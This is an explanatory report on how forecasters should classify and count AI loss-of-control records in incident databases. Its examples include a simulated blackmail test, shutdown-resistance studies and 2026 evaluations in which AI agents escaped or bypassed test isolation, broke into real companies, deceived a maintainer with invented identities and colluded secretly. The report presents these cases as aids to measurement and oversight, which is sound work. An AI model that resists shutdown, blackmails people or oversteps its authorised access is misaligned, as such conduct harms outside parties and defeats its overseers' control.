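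Anthropic's researchers had deliberately limited the model to two options, blackmailing the engineer or accepting its replacement. When it had other options, the model showed a strong tendency to choose ethical ones, such as emailing pleas to the decision-makers. Anthropic also found serious misbehavior of this kind difficult to elicit. It appeared when a scenario threatened the model's continued operation and prompted it to think about self-preservation, and it did not seem to affect the model's behavior in more ordinary circumstances.

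The blackmail test is therefore a simulated episode, since the company, the engineer and the affair were all inventions.

Several news outlets left the test setting out of their headlines. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4 blackmailed an engineer after learning it might be replaced* may be the most misleading, because it reads like an event in deployment with a human victim, although the article's opening sentence mentions tests. The BBC also left the setting out of its headline, *AI system resorts to blackmail if told it will be removed*, but explained in the article that the model could only choose between blackmail and accepting replacement. Nolan (2025) called the test "fictional and highly contrived" in the text of *Anthropic's new AI model threatened to reveal engineer's affair to avoid being shut down*, but the headline doesn't mention a test.

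Semafor's headline included the words "in simulations". These few articles aren't a representative sample, but they show that an accurate article can have a headline that omits the test setting. A forecaster who classifies records by their titles will therefore count some tests as real events.

Headlines can also mix up versions of a model. The PC Gamer headline that begins *Anthropic says its Claude AI will resort to blackmail in '84% of rollouts'* goes on to quote an independent researcher who found more strategic deception in the model than in any other. That quotation comes from Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, and concerns an early version that was much too willing to follow harmful instructions. Anthropic had no results from Apollo's tests for the final model, but believed from similar scenarios that it behaved roughly like other deployed models. An auditor who missed the difference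 could attribute the early version's results to the model customers used.

In the AIID, the HuffPost article about the blackmail test is report 5267. The article preserves the test setting well, mentioning the fictional company, the instruction about long-term consequences and the lack of other options, but it omits the 84% figure. The report page has no incident number, so it is unclear from the page whether the editors attached the article to an incident or filed it as an issue. Under the editors' guide, it should be an issue. The complete database, which can be downloaded from the AIID, should show which they did. If they attached it to an incident, a forecaster who counts incident IDs will include one event with no real victim.

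### The record that joins two experiments

AIM's record of May 27, 2025, combines the blackmail test with experiments in which AI models avoided a shutdown. Palisade Research, a group that looks for dangerous behavior in AI models, had announced the shutdown results on X. TechRepublic's *These AI Models From OpenAI Defy Shutdown Commands, Sabotage Scripts* (2025) reported that three OpenAI models (o3, codex-mini and o4-mini) had sabotaged their own shutdown mechanisms while working on a simple task.

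Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues later published a fuller study of shutdown resistance, which the philosopher David Thorstad describes in detail in *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026). The researchers gave thirteen models a list of math problems, and each model had to run a command to get the next problem. Partway through, they warned the model that running the command again would start a script that shut the model down. If the model managed to answer further problems anyway, they counted it as resisting shutdown.

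The three most capable models, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, resisted in 88% to 95% of runs. The results changed a great deal when the researchers added an instruction to comply with shutdown:

- GPT-5 stopped resisting entirely, and o3 resisted in only 2% of runs.
- Grok 4 still resisted in 72% of runs. When the researchers made it clear that shutdown mattered even if it interrupted the task, the figure was 67%.
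- Grok 4's resistance fell to 2% when the instruction gave shutdown priority over literally everything else.

Thorstad argues that the difficulty lies mostly with Grok 4, and that the other twelve models might even count as evidence against widespread resistance. He also cites a Google DeepMind team that eliminated the behavior in three leading models by telling them either how to shut themselves down or why they were being shut down. These results suggest that much of the resistance came from unclear instructions, but they don't overturn the original finding that three leading models kept working through a shutdown warning about nine times in ten.

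A secondhand account such as Thorstad's can introduce mistakes. In his description of the blackmail test, a supervisor plans to shut the model down at 5 p.m. The system card's description doesn't include that detail, which Thorstad credits to a separate study by Lynch and colleagues, so he seems to have combined two similar tests. This doesn't affect his figures for shutdown resistance, but an auditor should check them against the study by Schlatter and colleagues before using them in a forecast.

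Those figures also cannot all describe the experiments behind AIM's record, because OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, more than two months after the record's date. An auditor who attached the later results to the record would be including tests that nobody had run by that date.

The shutdown experiments are contained test actions because the models interfered with a real script on a test system and affected nobody outside it. The blackmail test is a simulated episode. One AIM record therefore covers two classes, and neither is an event in deployment.

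According to the record's explanation, too, no direct harm had occurred and the matter was "an AI Hazard rather than an AI Incident". But the page's web address is among those for incidents. The OECD's software also listed workers as the affected group and included psychological and reputational harm among the harm types, although the only worker in the blackmail test was the invented engineer. A forecaster who filtered the data for psychological harm to workers could retrieve this record and count the engineer as a real victim.

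AIM's April 2026 record on Claude Sonnet 4.5 is harder to misread. According to its summary, the model's blackmail, deception and cheating took place in "high-pressure simulations" and no real-world harm occurred. The record lists no affected groups or harm types, so a filter on those fields should exclude it. The explanation, generated by the OECD's software, again classifies the matter as a hazard because the article was about experimental findings and not an actual incident.

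Two other AIM records of laboratory work show why the label alone is not enough:

- The OECD's *OpenAI o3 Model Defies Shutdown Commands and Exposes Linux Kernel Vulnerability* (2025), dated two days before the blackmail record, joins Palisade's tests to a software flaw that o3 found in work by an independent researcher, Sean Heelan. The summary describes both as controlled tests, but someone who read only the title could imagine a model that escaped and then attacked Linux.
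- The OECD's *Frontier AI Models Exhibit Peer-Preservation, Defy Shutdown Orders* (2026) covers research at two University of California campuses on models that tried to prevent the shutdown of other models. Its summary credits the finding to researchers but doesn't describe the setting, so an auditor would need the study itself to assign a class.

The AIID also has an article about Palisade's work, the Hindustan Times' *AI models bypassed explicit orders to shut down, say researchers* (2025). Its opening sentence limits the finding to testing environments.

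If a forecaster has found eight real loss-of-control events in deployment and adds the two AIM records from May 2025 and the two from April 2026, the count rises to 12, which is 50% too high. The blackmail record and the Sonnet 4.5 record are correctly labeled as hazards, so including them would mean counting hazards as events. These records show how easily someone could make the mistake, but they are not evidence that any forecaster has made it.

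### A test percentage and a frequency in use

The 84% figure from the blackmail test can distort a forecast more than any single record. The Free Press Journal's *In Blackmail Mode, AI Threatens Engineers To Reveal Their 'Affairs'* reported that Claude tried blackmail "a jaw-dropping 84% of the time or more". The article mentions fictional scenarios, but a reader who remembers only the number could easily conclude that Claude blackmails most of the people it works with. PC Gamer's headline, which used the phrase "84% of rollouts", could mislead in a similar way because few readers outside the field know that a rollout is one run of a test. The wording makes the mistake easy to make, but it does not prove that anyone has used the figure as a base rate.

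The frequency in ordinary use depends on two numbers:

blackmail per session = chance that the situation arises × chance of blackmail once it has arisen

The test measured only the second number, under conditions its designers chose, and provides no information about the first. For the situation to arise in practice, an AI system would have to learn that it was going to be replaced, discover a damaging secret about the person responsible, have a way to use it, and see no better way to influence the decision.

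If all of this happened in one session out of a million, and the model then behaved as it did in the test, there would be 84 cases of blackmail in 100 million sessions. Someone who read 84% as the frequency in use would expect 84 million, which is a million times too many. (The one in a million is only an illustration, as nobody has published the real figure.)

The second number would probably be different in practice too. A real office assistant can usually email someone to object, and Claude Opus 4 strongly preferred to do that when it could. If this lowered the chance of blackmail from 84% to 10%, the 84 cases would become 10. The instruction to think about long-term goals may also have raised the test result, and many real users would never write such an instruction.

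The effect of the fictional setting is harder to determine. Anthropic warns that a model may recognize a scenario as fictional and act differently than it would in a real one. In at least one of its audit conversations, Claude Opus 4 objected that the whole exchange rested on a fictional premise. A model that suspects a test might behave better because it expects someone to be watching, or worse because it thinks nobody can get hurt, so the 84% could be too high or too low.

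In the shutdown experiments, GPT-5 resisted in roughly nine runs out of ten, but it never resisted when the only change was a request to comply added to the instructions. Each rate applies only to the instructions used in those runs, so a forecaster would need to know which instructions people use in practice.

Evidence about actual use has to come from other sources. One is a 2025 Anthropic post about a wider set of blackmail experiments on models from several companies. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) reproduces part of the post. Anthropic wrote that it was not aware of any such behavior in real-world deployments of its own or other companies' models. This is some evidence, but it is not a measured rate of zero. A company sees little of how its rivals' customers use their models, and a blackmail victim has good reasons to keep quiet. The statement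 also can't cover anything after 2025.

Test percentages are still useful for comparing models in the same scenario and for showing that a model is capable of a behavior. A forecaster who has a separate estimate of how often the situation arises can also use them as the second number in the calculation above. That estimate needs regular updating. If companies connect AI agents to many more email accounts, the situation could arise more often, and blackmail could become more common even if the models stay the same.

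## Tests that harmed outside parties

In 2026, some of the best-documented cases of AI agents breaking into real companies happened during evaluations. A forecaster who finds an invented engineer and an imaginary drone attack in the sources may want to delete every record that mentions a test, but that would also remove these break-ins.

Excluding every incident described as a test could even remove events that had nothing to do with evaluating AI. The AI Incident Database's *AI agent system developers* page lists Incident 1672, in which an OpenAI model reportedly deleted a software engineer's production database "during local testing". The engineer seems to have been testing his own software rather than the model, so the incident belongs under deployment.

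### OpenAI and Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was measuring how well its models could find and exploit security weaknesses. It had tried to keep the test system off the internet, but on July 8 agents began getting around the controls. They inferred that Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and datasets, might have solutions to their tasks. Between July 11 and 13 they compromised parts of its production infrastructure, obtained credentials and some internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories. OpenAI's technical report attributes most of this activity to a research model the company never meant to release, and the rest to GPT-5.6 Sol.

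Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on July 16, before OpenAI knew that its own agents were responsible. OpenAI detected suspicious activity on July 19, connected it to Hugging Face the next day and publicly disclosed its agents' role on July 21. OpenAI had missed earlier warnings. On June 27 a monitoring tool had alerted staff to unusual activity by agents in the same kind of evaluation, and the staff on call advised that there was no need to stop the run. On July 5 OpenAI took a compromised internal service offline, and it resumed its cyber evaluations two days later.

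A forecaster who counted outside victims from the list of harmed parties in the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1604* would find one, when there were at least two. The list contains only Hugging Face and OpenAI itself. But a Reuters article attached to the record reports that the agents also compromised a customer of Modal Labs, another technology company, and OpenAI's report likewise describes an attack on one other service.

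AIM labels the event an incident even though it happened in a test. The OECD's *OpenAI AI Models Escape Containment and Hack Hugging Face* (2026) says this is because the system's malfunction led directly to an attack on Hugging Face's infrastructure. AIM had treated the simulated blackmail as a hazard, so in these cases its software classified tests by their effects.

### Anthropic's four cases

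OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to review its own cybersecurity evaluations. These were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a machine and retrieve hidden information. Anthropic had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but the connection was open because of a misunderstanding with Irregular, the outside firm that built the exercises.

On July 30 Anthropic disclosed three incidents, and in September it added a fourth:

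- Incident 1627: Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared its name with the fictional target, in four separate runs. The September account adds that it downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records.
- Incident 1628: Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package in a public registry, where it stayed for about an hour. The package ran on 15 real systems. One belonged to a security company, and the model used that company's credentials to get further into its systems.
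- Incident 1629: An internal research model failed to reach its fictional target, scanned about 9,000 others and broke into a real company's application. It stopped when it concluded that the target was real.
- Incident 1685: In January 2026 an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 gained administrator access to a third party's system, after it had been unable to abort its task.

The July cases might have gone unnoticed if Anthropic hadn't looked for them. It reached two of the three organizations before publishing, and neither had noticed the intrusion. The first review missed a set of transcripts from runs with internet access, which contained the January case. Anthropic found them in August while preparing material for an independent investigation by METR. According to Anthropic's September assessment, the company then scanned about 481 million transcripts from evaluations, training and other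 work, and found no other case of similar or worse severity.

### Meta, Google and a shared supplier

The AIID has similar but much less detailed records for two more companies. In Incident 1649, Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 reportedly exploited a weakness in a real third-party service during a cybersecurity evaluation. In Incident 1700, Google's Gemini reportedly accessed the protected systems of three companies during an evaluation in May 2026. The AIID lists one report for the Google case, compared with 16 for each of Anthropic's July cases. A forecaster can include the Google case provisionally but should look for a statement from Google before relying on the figure of three companies.

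The OECD's *AI Security Testing Failures Lead to Unauthorized System Access* (2026) groups the Meta case with others from OpenAI and Anthropic and attributes them to a misconfigured test environment. Irregular managed all of the tests. The OpenAI case may be the one described in Digital Trends' *AI models from Anthropic and OpenAI were caught breaking the rules again*, in which a model hacked a real website after an outside laboratory mistakenly gave it internet access. The Hugging Face attack happened on OpenAI's own systems.

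If one supplier's mistake led to most of these break-ins at several companies, the cases are not independent, and fixing that mistake could end most such cases at once. A forecaster who counted each one separately when estimating how often models break into companies would be too confident in the resulting rate. That rate would probably also be too high for a year in which suppliers check their connections.

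The cause also matters for forecasts about escape. OpenAI's agents broke through controls that were meant to isolate them. Anthropic's models went through a connection that someone had left open, and so, by the OECD's account, did Meta's. The AIID has seven records of these four companies' break-ins, and all seven describe unauthorized access to outsiders' systems during tests, but only the Hugging Face record clearly describes an escape from containment. (The cause of the Google case is unclear from its record.)

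### The UK institute's 122 runs

The AI Security Institute (AISI), a UK government body that tests advanced AI models, also had a case in the same month. It was comparing two cyber ranges, simulated networks for security exercises, and ran seven models on them 122 times in total. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, the researchers had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, the filters that normally block dangerous activity.

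In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet. Mythos 5 took the most serious ones when it tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project. It invented several identities to pressure a maintainer into approving the code, but the maintainer refused. Agents also sent real people messages, some of which contained harmful files. AISI's general security monitoring raised an alert on July 28, and staff stopped all the runs within an hour.

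AISI found no resulting real-world harm, although some actions had limited effects outside the test. The AI Incident Database covers the whole episode in one record, Incident 1633, which lists open-source maintainers and GitHub users among the harmed parties. The database's editors could justify the record as a near harm even if nobody suffered lasting damage, because the maintainer who stopped the code was independent of the AI system.

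No agent tried to break out of AISI's test environment, but the test had effects outside it. A forecaster who searched only for models that "broke out" would therefore miss this case.

### Sorting by setting and by effect

Two simple rules can separate these cases from fictional ones. One excludes by setting, dropping a record if the event took place in an evaluation or training run. The other excludes by effect, dropping a record if the event affected no real person or organization other than the one running the test.

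Here is what each rule does with the cases above, the Claude Opus 4 blackmail test and one other AIID record, Incident 1803, in which an OpenAI agent reportedly compromised one of the company's own servers during an evaluation:

| Case | Kept when excluding by setting? | Kept when excluding by effect? |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 blackmail test | No | No |
| OpenAI's own server (1803) | No | No |
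| Hugging Face (1604) | No | Yes |
| Anthropic's July cases (1627, 1628, 1629) | No | Yes |
| Anthropic's January case (1685) | No | Yes |
| Meta (1649) | No | Yes |
| Google (1700) | No | Yes |
| AISI's runs (1633) | No | Yes, if failed attempts on real people count |
| Engineer's deleted database (1672) | Yes | Yes |

A rule that excludes cases by setting keeps one of these 11, and a rule that excludes them by effect keeps nine. The two rules agree about the blackmail test and the deleted database. They disagree only about tests that had outside effects, but there were many of those in 2026, and this list is incomplete. For example, it omits AIID Incident 1774, in which agents under evaluation reportedly accessed confidential records at organizations in India.

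Excluding incidents by their effect also omits some relevant cases. Incident 1803 would matter to someone forecasting how often agents exceed their limits, regardless of who owns the server. For that forecast, it should be counted as a contained action, separately from the cases with outside victims.

### The case for leaving tests out

The main argument for excluding these incidents by setting is that the test conditions were unusual. OpenAI's models ran without the cyber safeguards, standing instructions and automatic reviews that its products have. Anthropic's and AISI's tests also ran without cyber classifiers. In all the tests, the model's task was to attack something, which few customers ask for. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler concluded that the disclosures by OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI are "not evidence of ordinary production deployment".

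Anthropic checked part of this argument by running its safeguards on the transcripts of its three July cases. The cyber classifiers from one of its released models would have blocked all three. A different filter, for dangerous autonomous actions in products such as its coding tool Claude Code, would have blocked two. The company ran these tests itself and in retrospect, but they support the view that the same behavior would cause less harm in deployment. They don't show that models would attempt it less often.

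OpenAI's report describes two training runs from May 2026 that weaken the point about tasks that invite attacks, because nobody had asked for an attack in either. One agent had to complete a spreadsheet but couldn't open the files it needed, so it tried to compromise an internal service to get internet access. Another used a Hugging Face user's exposed credentials to search for a scientific data file. Both agents had ordinary tasks but lacked something they needed, and customers often give agents tasks like that.

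There is also at least one sign of similar behavior in deployment. In the AIID's Incident 1642, an agent reportedly exploited a gym's booking system and removed another member from a waitlist. If its user hadn't asked for that, the agent overstepped in ordinary use and harmed a stranger. The incident is far less serious than the Hugging Face one, but it makes it harder to argue that such behavior occurs only in laboratories.

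### The case for keeping them

These tests had real victims, including the security company whose credentials were stolen in Incident 1628. A forecast of how many outside organizations AI agents will break into next year therefore has to include break-ins during tests, unless its question excludes them. Leaving them out would make the base rate too low and could leave hardly any events of this kind to count.

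Incidents in testing also have their own base rate. Companies evaluate every major model, often before release, and train models in similar environments. If they run more tests with more capable models, outsiders will face more risk even if customers never see a problem. AISI makes this point in its report, warning of harm from capable agents that work in internal research settings and exceed their authorized scope.

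These arguments don't contradict the ones for exclusion. The unusual conditions are a good reason not to use test events as evidence about customers' agents, and the real victims are a good reason not to delete those events. A forecaster can respect both by keeping two counts, one for tests with outside effect and one for events in deployment. Each then gets its own exposure, and they come together only in a forecast of total harm:

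expected events = (rate per test run × number of test runs) + (rate per use × number of uses)

A made-up example shows how counting test and deployment events together can produce bad forecasts. In one year, eight tests affect outside parties and two similar events occur in deployment, for a total of ten. The next year, companies isolate their tests properly, which cuts the test count to one. Customers also use ten times as many agents, and the rate of events per agent stays the same, so the deployment count rises to 20. A forecast based on the previous year's total would be ten events, less than half the 21 that occurred. If deployment had stayed flat instead, the total would have been three, and the same forecast would have been more than three times the actual number.

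### Why 10 in 122 is not a deployment rate

AISI's figures include a denominator, so a forecaster can calculate a rate of 8.2% (10 of 122 runs). Like the 84% from the blackmail test, that rate doesn't carry over to ordinary use. AISI says it doesn't yet know how likely the behavior is outside testing and has no clear indication of similar activity there.

The test conditions were part of the problem. Internet access was open, filters were missing, and in some runs a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe that it couldn't solve the task without exceeding its scope. AISI thinks near-impossible tasks push models toward more transgressive solutions, though agents also misbehaved in some runs with proper instructions.

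The average also hides large differences between models. The two GPT-5.6 Sol actions came from a single run, so Mythos 5 must account for the other nine of the ten:

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 3% |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0% |

If AISI had used Mythos 5 for all 122 runs and changed nothing else, it could have expected about 26 such runs instead of 10. The 8.2% rate therefore partly reflects how often AISI ran each model, and customers use a different mix of models.

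The ten runs were also not independent. One agent left public messages with instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used them. AISI says that most of the 19 actions came from a single sustained line of activity. The ten runs are therefore weaker evidence than ten separate cases would be, and a standard margin of error for 10 out of 122 would be too narrow.

The rate also depends on the choice of evaluation. These 122 runs are public because something went wrong in them. AISI is still auditing its earlier evaluations for similar behavior, and if most show none, the rate across all its cyber tests will be lower than 8.2%. A forecaster would need to include the runs from evaluations without such incidents before using the figure even for AISI's own testing.

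Anthropic's July review found six runs with unauthorized access among 141,006, or about 1 in 23,500. AISI's share is roughly 1,900 times higher, partly because Anthropic counted successful break-ins and AISI counted any unsanctioned action, including failed attempts. Since two sets of cyber evaluations can differ this much, neither is a sensible basis for estimating rates in office work or customer service.

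### When the model thinks the target is fictional

Claude Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote in its reasoning that it was in a simulation. Early in its run, it noted that if the internet were real, publishing the package would be a real attack and unacceptable. It then concluded that the internet was not real, partly because the systems gave the year as 2026.

A count by effect includes Incident 1628 because the package ran on 15 real systems, whether or not the model believed its target was fictional. That belief matters a great deal for a forecast about models that disobey or deceive their operators, because a model that sincerely believes it is attacking a fictional company may think it is following instructions.

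In July, Anthropic largely took Claude's statements at face value and considered the incidents closer to operational failures than to alignment failures, in which a model doesn't act as its developers intend. By September it had changed its mind, and it now says it shouldn't have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based only on Claude's statements.

Several experiments led to the change. Researchers showed separate copies of Mythos 5 individual pieces of evidence from the incident without the preceding context, and the copies were much more likely to recognize that the system was real. The researchers also restarted the model partway through its run with clearer signs that the internet was real. It acknowledged a greater chance of harm but mostly continued, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic calls this biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence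 in ways that justify what it is already doing. That description seems more accurate than calling it an honest mistake, though the experiments can't establish exactly what the model believed during the original run.

Anthropic also built a simulated version of the scenario. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of runs, and two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, behaved similarly in roughly 30%. Both sorting rules exclude these runs from an event count because they affected no outside party. The results suggest that the behavior is becoming less common, but the newer models took harmful actions only after stating, correctly in this case, that their environment was simulated.

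### When the model knows the target is real

Claude Opus 4.7 eventually recognized in all four runs that the company it was attacking was real, but it never stopped. In its September assessment, Anthropic was more concerned about Mythos 5, even though Opus 4.7's behavior looks like the clearest misconduct of the three July cases. Opus 4.7 had assumed that the real company was part of the exercise because the names matched and it could reach the company from the exercise network. When researchers added clues that nobody had authorized the attack, the model went ahead much less often.

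An attack on a real target may still be authorized. Opus 4.7 identified its targets as real but hardly ever checked whether it was authorized to attack them, which Anthropic considers reckless. A security professional in the same position would be expected to ask whether the attack was authorized.

Incident 1629 still counts as harm to an outside party because the internal research model had broken into a company before it stopped. The model may have stopped only by chance, since it usually continued the attack when Anthropic restarted the run from various points.

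These distinctions can change the count even when the events are the same. METR's list includes only cases where an agent knowingly overstepped. On a strict reading, none of the three July cases qualifies, because Mythos 5 said the target was fictional and Opus 4.7 thought it was in scope. On a looser reading, Opus 4.7 qualifies because it continued against a real company, and Mythos 5 could also qualify based on Anthropic's September evidence. The count therefore ranges from zero to two, while counting by effect gives three on any reading.

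It is safer to sort incidents by effect first and to record separately whether the model recognized that the target was real, whether it had reason to think it was authorized, and whether it stopped. Each entry needs its source and date, since companies revise their accounts. A forecaster who wants to know how often models knowingly disobey can then calculate a low and a high rate from the same list. For AISI's runs, the question of what the agents knew has to stay undecided, because AISI's analysis of their beliefs has so far been mixed. Incident 1633 can still be counted as a test with outside effects, because a real maintainer had to reject the code.

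## Counting each event once and dating it

A forecaster who has classified every record correctly can still count the same break-in several times. AIM has at least 12 records that name Hugging Face as a target of OpenAI's agents in July 2026. The AI Incident Database has one record of the attack, Incident 1604, with 12 source documents attached.

### How software splits one event

AIM's software adds articles to an event's record for only four days. The OECD warns in its methodology that later articles will probably end up as a separate event. The later check for existing records with similar summaries should catch some of these. To measure similarity, the software turns each summary into a vector, a long list of numbers that represents the meaning of the text, and calculates the cosine of the angle between two vectors:

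similarity = (a · b) ÷ (|a| × |b|)

The result is 1 when the vectors point in the same direction and near 0 when the texts have little in common.

The software writes a summary when it adds an event, so the summary leaves out anything journalists learned after that week. New disclosures about the Hugging Face attack came out on July 16, 21 and 28, and on August 26, when OpenAI published its technical report. Some of the behavior was already public by then, but Insurance Journal's *OpenAI Report Says Its Network Was Hacked* (2026) noted that many of the details were new.

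These disclosures all came more than four days apart. Each led to articles that came too late to be included in the earlier record and had a different emphasis, which probably explains most of the duplicates. An event that journalists cover for a day or two is much less likely to be split across several records. Duplication therefore inflates the count most for famous events, and several of the 2026 loss-of-control cases were very famous.

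### The Hugging Face attack as a count

Seven of the 12 AIM records have dates from July 20 to September 6, 2026, and AIM labels all seven as incidents:

- The OECD's *Autonomous AI Agent Breaches Hugging Face Infrastructure*, from July 20, covers the break-in before anyone had publicly identified the agent's owner.
- The OECD's record of the escape from containment covers the same break-in after OpenAI admitted responsibility.
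- The OECD's *OpenAI AI Agent Escapes Containment, Hacks Hugging Face in Multi-Day Breach* adds the correct dates, July 11 to 13, and the involvement of the FBI. It adds no event.
- The OECD's *OpenAI AI Models Escape Testing Environment, Breach Hugging Face and Other Platforms* adds four more victims of the same operation.
- The OECD's *OpenAI Rogue AI Agent Hacks Hugging Face and Modal Labs Customer* adds the Modal Labs customer, who may already be among those four.
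- The OECD's *OpenAI AI Agents Autonomously Coordinate and Execute Cyberattacks on Hugging Face* adds months of secret coordination between agents and their attacks on OpenAI's own systems.
- The OECD's *OpenAI AI Agents Orchestrate Unauthorized Takeover of German Wiki*, from September 6, adds a different event. Agents took over DseWiki, a German programming site, and posted more than 18,000 messages there.

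Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*, reports that the wiki takeover happened earlier in the year and involved a different group of OpenAI's agents. OpenAI confirmed it only after Reuters reported it. So one of the seven records adds a second event with an outside victim, and another adds attacks that stayed inside OpenAI.

| What the forecaster counts in the seven records | Total |
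|---|---|
| Records | 7 |
| Operations that affected outsiders | 2 |
| Those operations, plus the attacks on OpenAI's own systems as one more | 3 |
| Outside organizations affected | 6 or 7 |

Counting the seven records as seven operations against outsiders would overstate the number of operations by 250%. By coincidence, seven is close to the number of victims.

The other five records add no details of the attack, and some would be hard to match automatically. The OECD's *Rogue AI System Hacks Startup, Triggering 'Skynet Day' Fears* (2026) dates the hack to July 22, nine days after it ended. Anyone who matched records by date would mistake it for a new attack.

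The summary of the OECD's *OpenAI Investigates AI Agents Escaping Containment and Causing Security Breaches* (2026) mentions breaches at Hugging Face and Modal, but the generated explanation calls the event a hazard with "no indication of realized harm." AIM therefore lists the same attack as both an incident and a hazard, and a forecaster who kept separate totals would count it in both.

Two of the records cover reactions to the attack. The OECD's *OpenAI Slows AI Development After AI Agent Hacks Hugging Face* (2026) reports OpenAI's decision to pause some of its work. The OECD's *Autonomous AI Models Escape Testing, Attack Hugging Face, Prompting US Investigation* (2026) reports an investigation by the state of Alabama. AIM labels both as incidents. AIID editors would normally attach such news to the existing ID as a response. The last of the five records combines the attack with other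 companies' cases.

### How common duplicates are

The Hugging Face attack is one case, chosen because it was prominent, and it can't be used to estimate AIM's general duplication rate. The OECD's methodology gives no such rate, and web searches found no published estimate, so dividing every AIM count by 12, or even by two, would be a guess.

A forecaster could estimate the rate from a random sample of records. For each sampled record, search AIM for all the records of the same event, call their number m, and give the sampled record a weight of 1/m. The weights add up to an estimate of how many separate events the sample represents:

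events per record = (sum of 1/m) ÷ number of records sampled

Suppose 80 records in a sample of 100 are the only record of their event, 10 belong to events with two records each, and 10 belong to events with five. The weights add up to 80 + 5 + 2 = 87, so the raw count is about 15% too high. If the search misses some duplicates, m is too small and the corrected count will still be too high. The sample also has to contain the same kind of records as the forecast uses. Most of AIM concerns topics such as deepfakes and cars, so its overall duplication rate would probably be too low for escapes that were in the news for two months.

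### The Nigerian kidnappings

Political scientists and journalists faced this problem before AI incident collections existed. In April 2014 the armed group Boko Haram abducted more than 200 schoolgirls from Chibok, Nigeria. On May 13 the data journalism site FiveThirtyEight published an article that mapped kidnappings in the country and claimed they were accelerating. The data came from GDELT (the Global Database of Events, Language and Tone), which software compiles from news stories. OpenNews quotes FiveThirtyEight's claim of 2,285 kidnappings in the first four months of 2014, or about 19 a day.

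Erin Simpson, a conflict data specialist who had worked on GDELT's software, used Twitter to criticize FiveThirtyEight's article on kidnappings (StatsChat, *One of the things social media is good for*, 2014). FiveThirtyEight published a correction three days after the article. According to the text reproduced in Durusau's *Mapping Kidnappings in Nigeria (Updated)* (2014), its editors admitted that GDELT collects "media reports, not discrete events" and that they should have written about media reports of kidnappings.

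Salon's *FiveThirtyEight issues brutally honest correction* (2014) reported that the editors also admitted failing to normalize the data in two of the graphics. Without adjusting for the total volume of news, a growing number of articles can look like a growing number of kidnappings. AIM's software groups articles before it creates a record, so its error is probably much smaller than FiveThirtyEight's. But both errors grow with media attention, and one mass abduction reported worldwide will distort a trend more than a hundred kidnappings covered only by local papers will.

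### Records that join several events

Grouping records can also remove separate events from the count. The OECD's *AI Models Escape Sandboxes, Launch Cyberattacks and Breach Security* (2026) covers cases from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the Chinese company Moonshot in one entry. It is the only one of the 12 Hugging Face records that mentions Moonshot. A forecaster who kept the July 20 record and deleted the other 11 as duplicates would lose the Moonshot case and the German wiki.

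When a record combines several events, its label may fit only some of them. The OECD's *AI Models Exploit Security Vulnerabilities During Testing, Raising Safety Concerns* (2026) combines the break-ins by Meta's, Anthropic's and OpenAI's models with the AISI test in which an agent invented identities to deceive developers. According to the generated explanation, the incident label is based on the attempts on open-source projects, "despite no successful harm". That reasonably describes the AISI test but not the break-ins, several of which succeeded. The summary also credits AISI with revealing all the cases, although Anthropic, for one, had disclosed its own.

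The OECD's *AI Agents Secretly Collude and Attack Systems, Prompting Global Cybersecurity Warnings* (2026) combines an event, in which OpenAI's agents formed a secret network to cheat on tests, with a forecast, in which more than 100 technology companies warned that AI-driven cyberattacks are escalating.

Splitting one event into several records and joining several events in one record partly cancel in a yearly total, but not reliably. In AIM's coverage of summer 2026, the Hugging Face attack has far too many records, while the Moonshot case may only share a record with other events.

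### Merging records by hand

The following procedure deals with both errors:

1. Split each record into the separate events it describes. Give each event its own line, and keep the record's ID or address beside it.
2. On each line, write down the actor, the victim, the date of the action and the mechanism. The actor should be as specific as the sources allow, down to the model or group of agents.
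3. Merge lines that agree on all four. A blank is not a disagreement. AIM's July 20 record doesn't identify the agent's owner, but everything else matches the later records.
4. If lines differ only in the victim, treat them as one event with several victims, and note how many.
5. If the dates differ, check them against the primary document before deciding. The July 22 date disappears at this step.
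6. If the actors or the true dates differ, keep the lines apart, even if the same company was responsible. This is what separates the German wiki from Hugging Face.
7. Attach pauses, investigations and lawsuits to the event that caused them.

The mechanism matters most for matching records when the victim is unknown. Anthropic didn't name the three organizations its models broke into, so a forecaster can't match the two records of the disclosure in the OECD's AIM by victim. But both records, dated July 30 and September 1, describe three organizations and a misconfigured test, which is enough to merge them.

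What counts as one event also depends on the measure of exposure. Anthropic's three July cases came from six runs, because Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the same company in four of them. The numerator for a rate per run is therefore six, but a forecast of how many organizations will suffer a break-in should use the number of victims.

### Variants and campaigns in the AIID

Human editors avoid most of these duplicates, but two of the rules in their guide also affect the count.

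Atherton and McGregor define a variant as a distinct incident with the same AI system as a known incident, substantially similar causes and substantially similar harms. The AIID groups variants under the first reported incident, so they don't add to the number of IDs. Editors could not research each case separately if, for example, a facial recognition system misidentified people at a checkpoint every day. But to a forecaster, a failure that happened 500 times may look the same as one that happened once. The three Anthropic cases from July have separate IDs, which fits the rule because each involved a different model. Editors may also depart from the rule when grouping would hide different actors, places or consequences.

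The other rule allows a campaign and one of its parts to have separate IDs if both are useful to readers and the part has its own documented date, victim, mechanism or consequence. Editors could keep Incident 1604 for the whole operation and open another ID for the Modal Labs customer, linking the two as related incidents rather than marking one as a duplicate. A forecaster who added them up would then count the customer twice. Forecasters can avoid this by choosing one level, campaigns or parts, and following the links between related incidents before counting.

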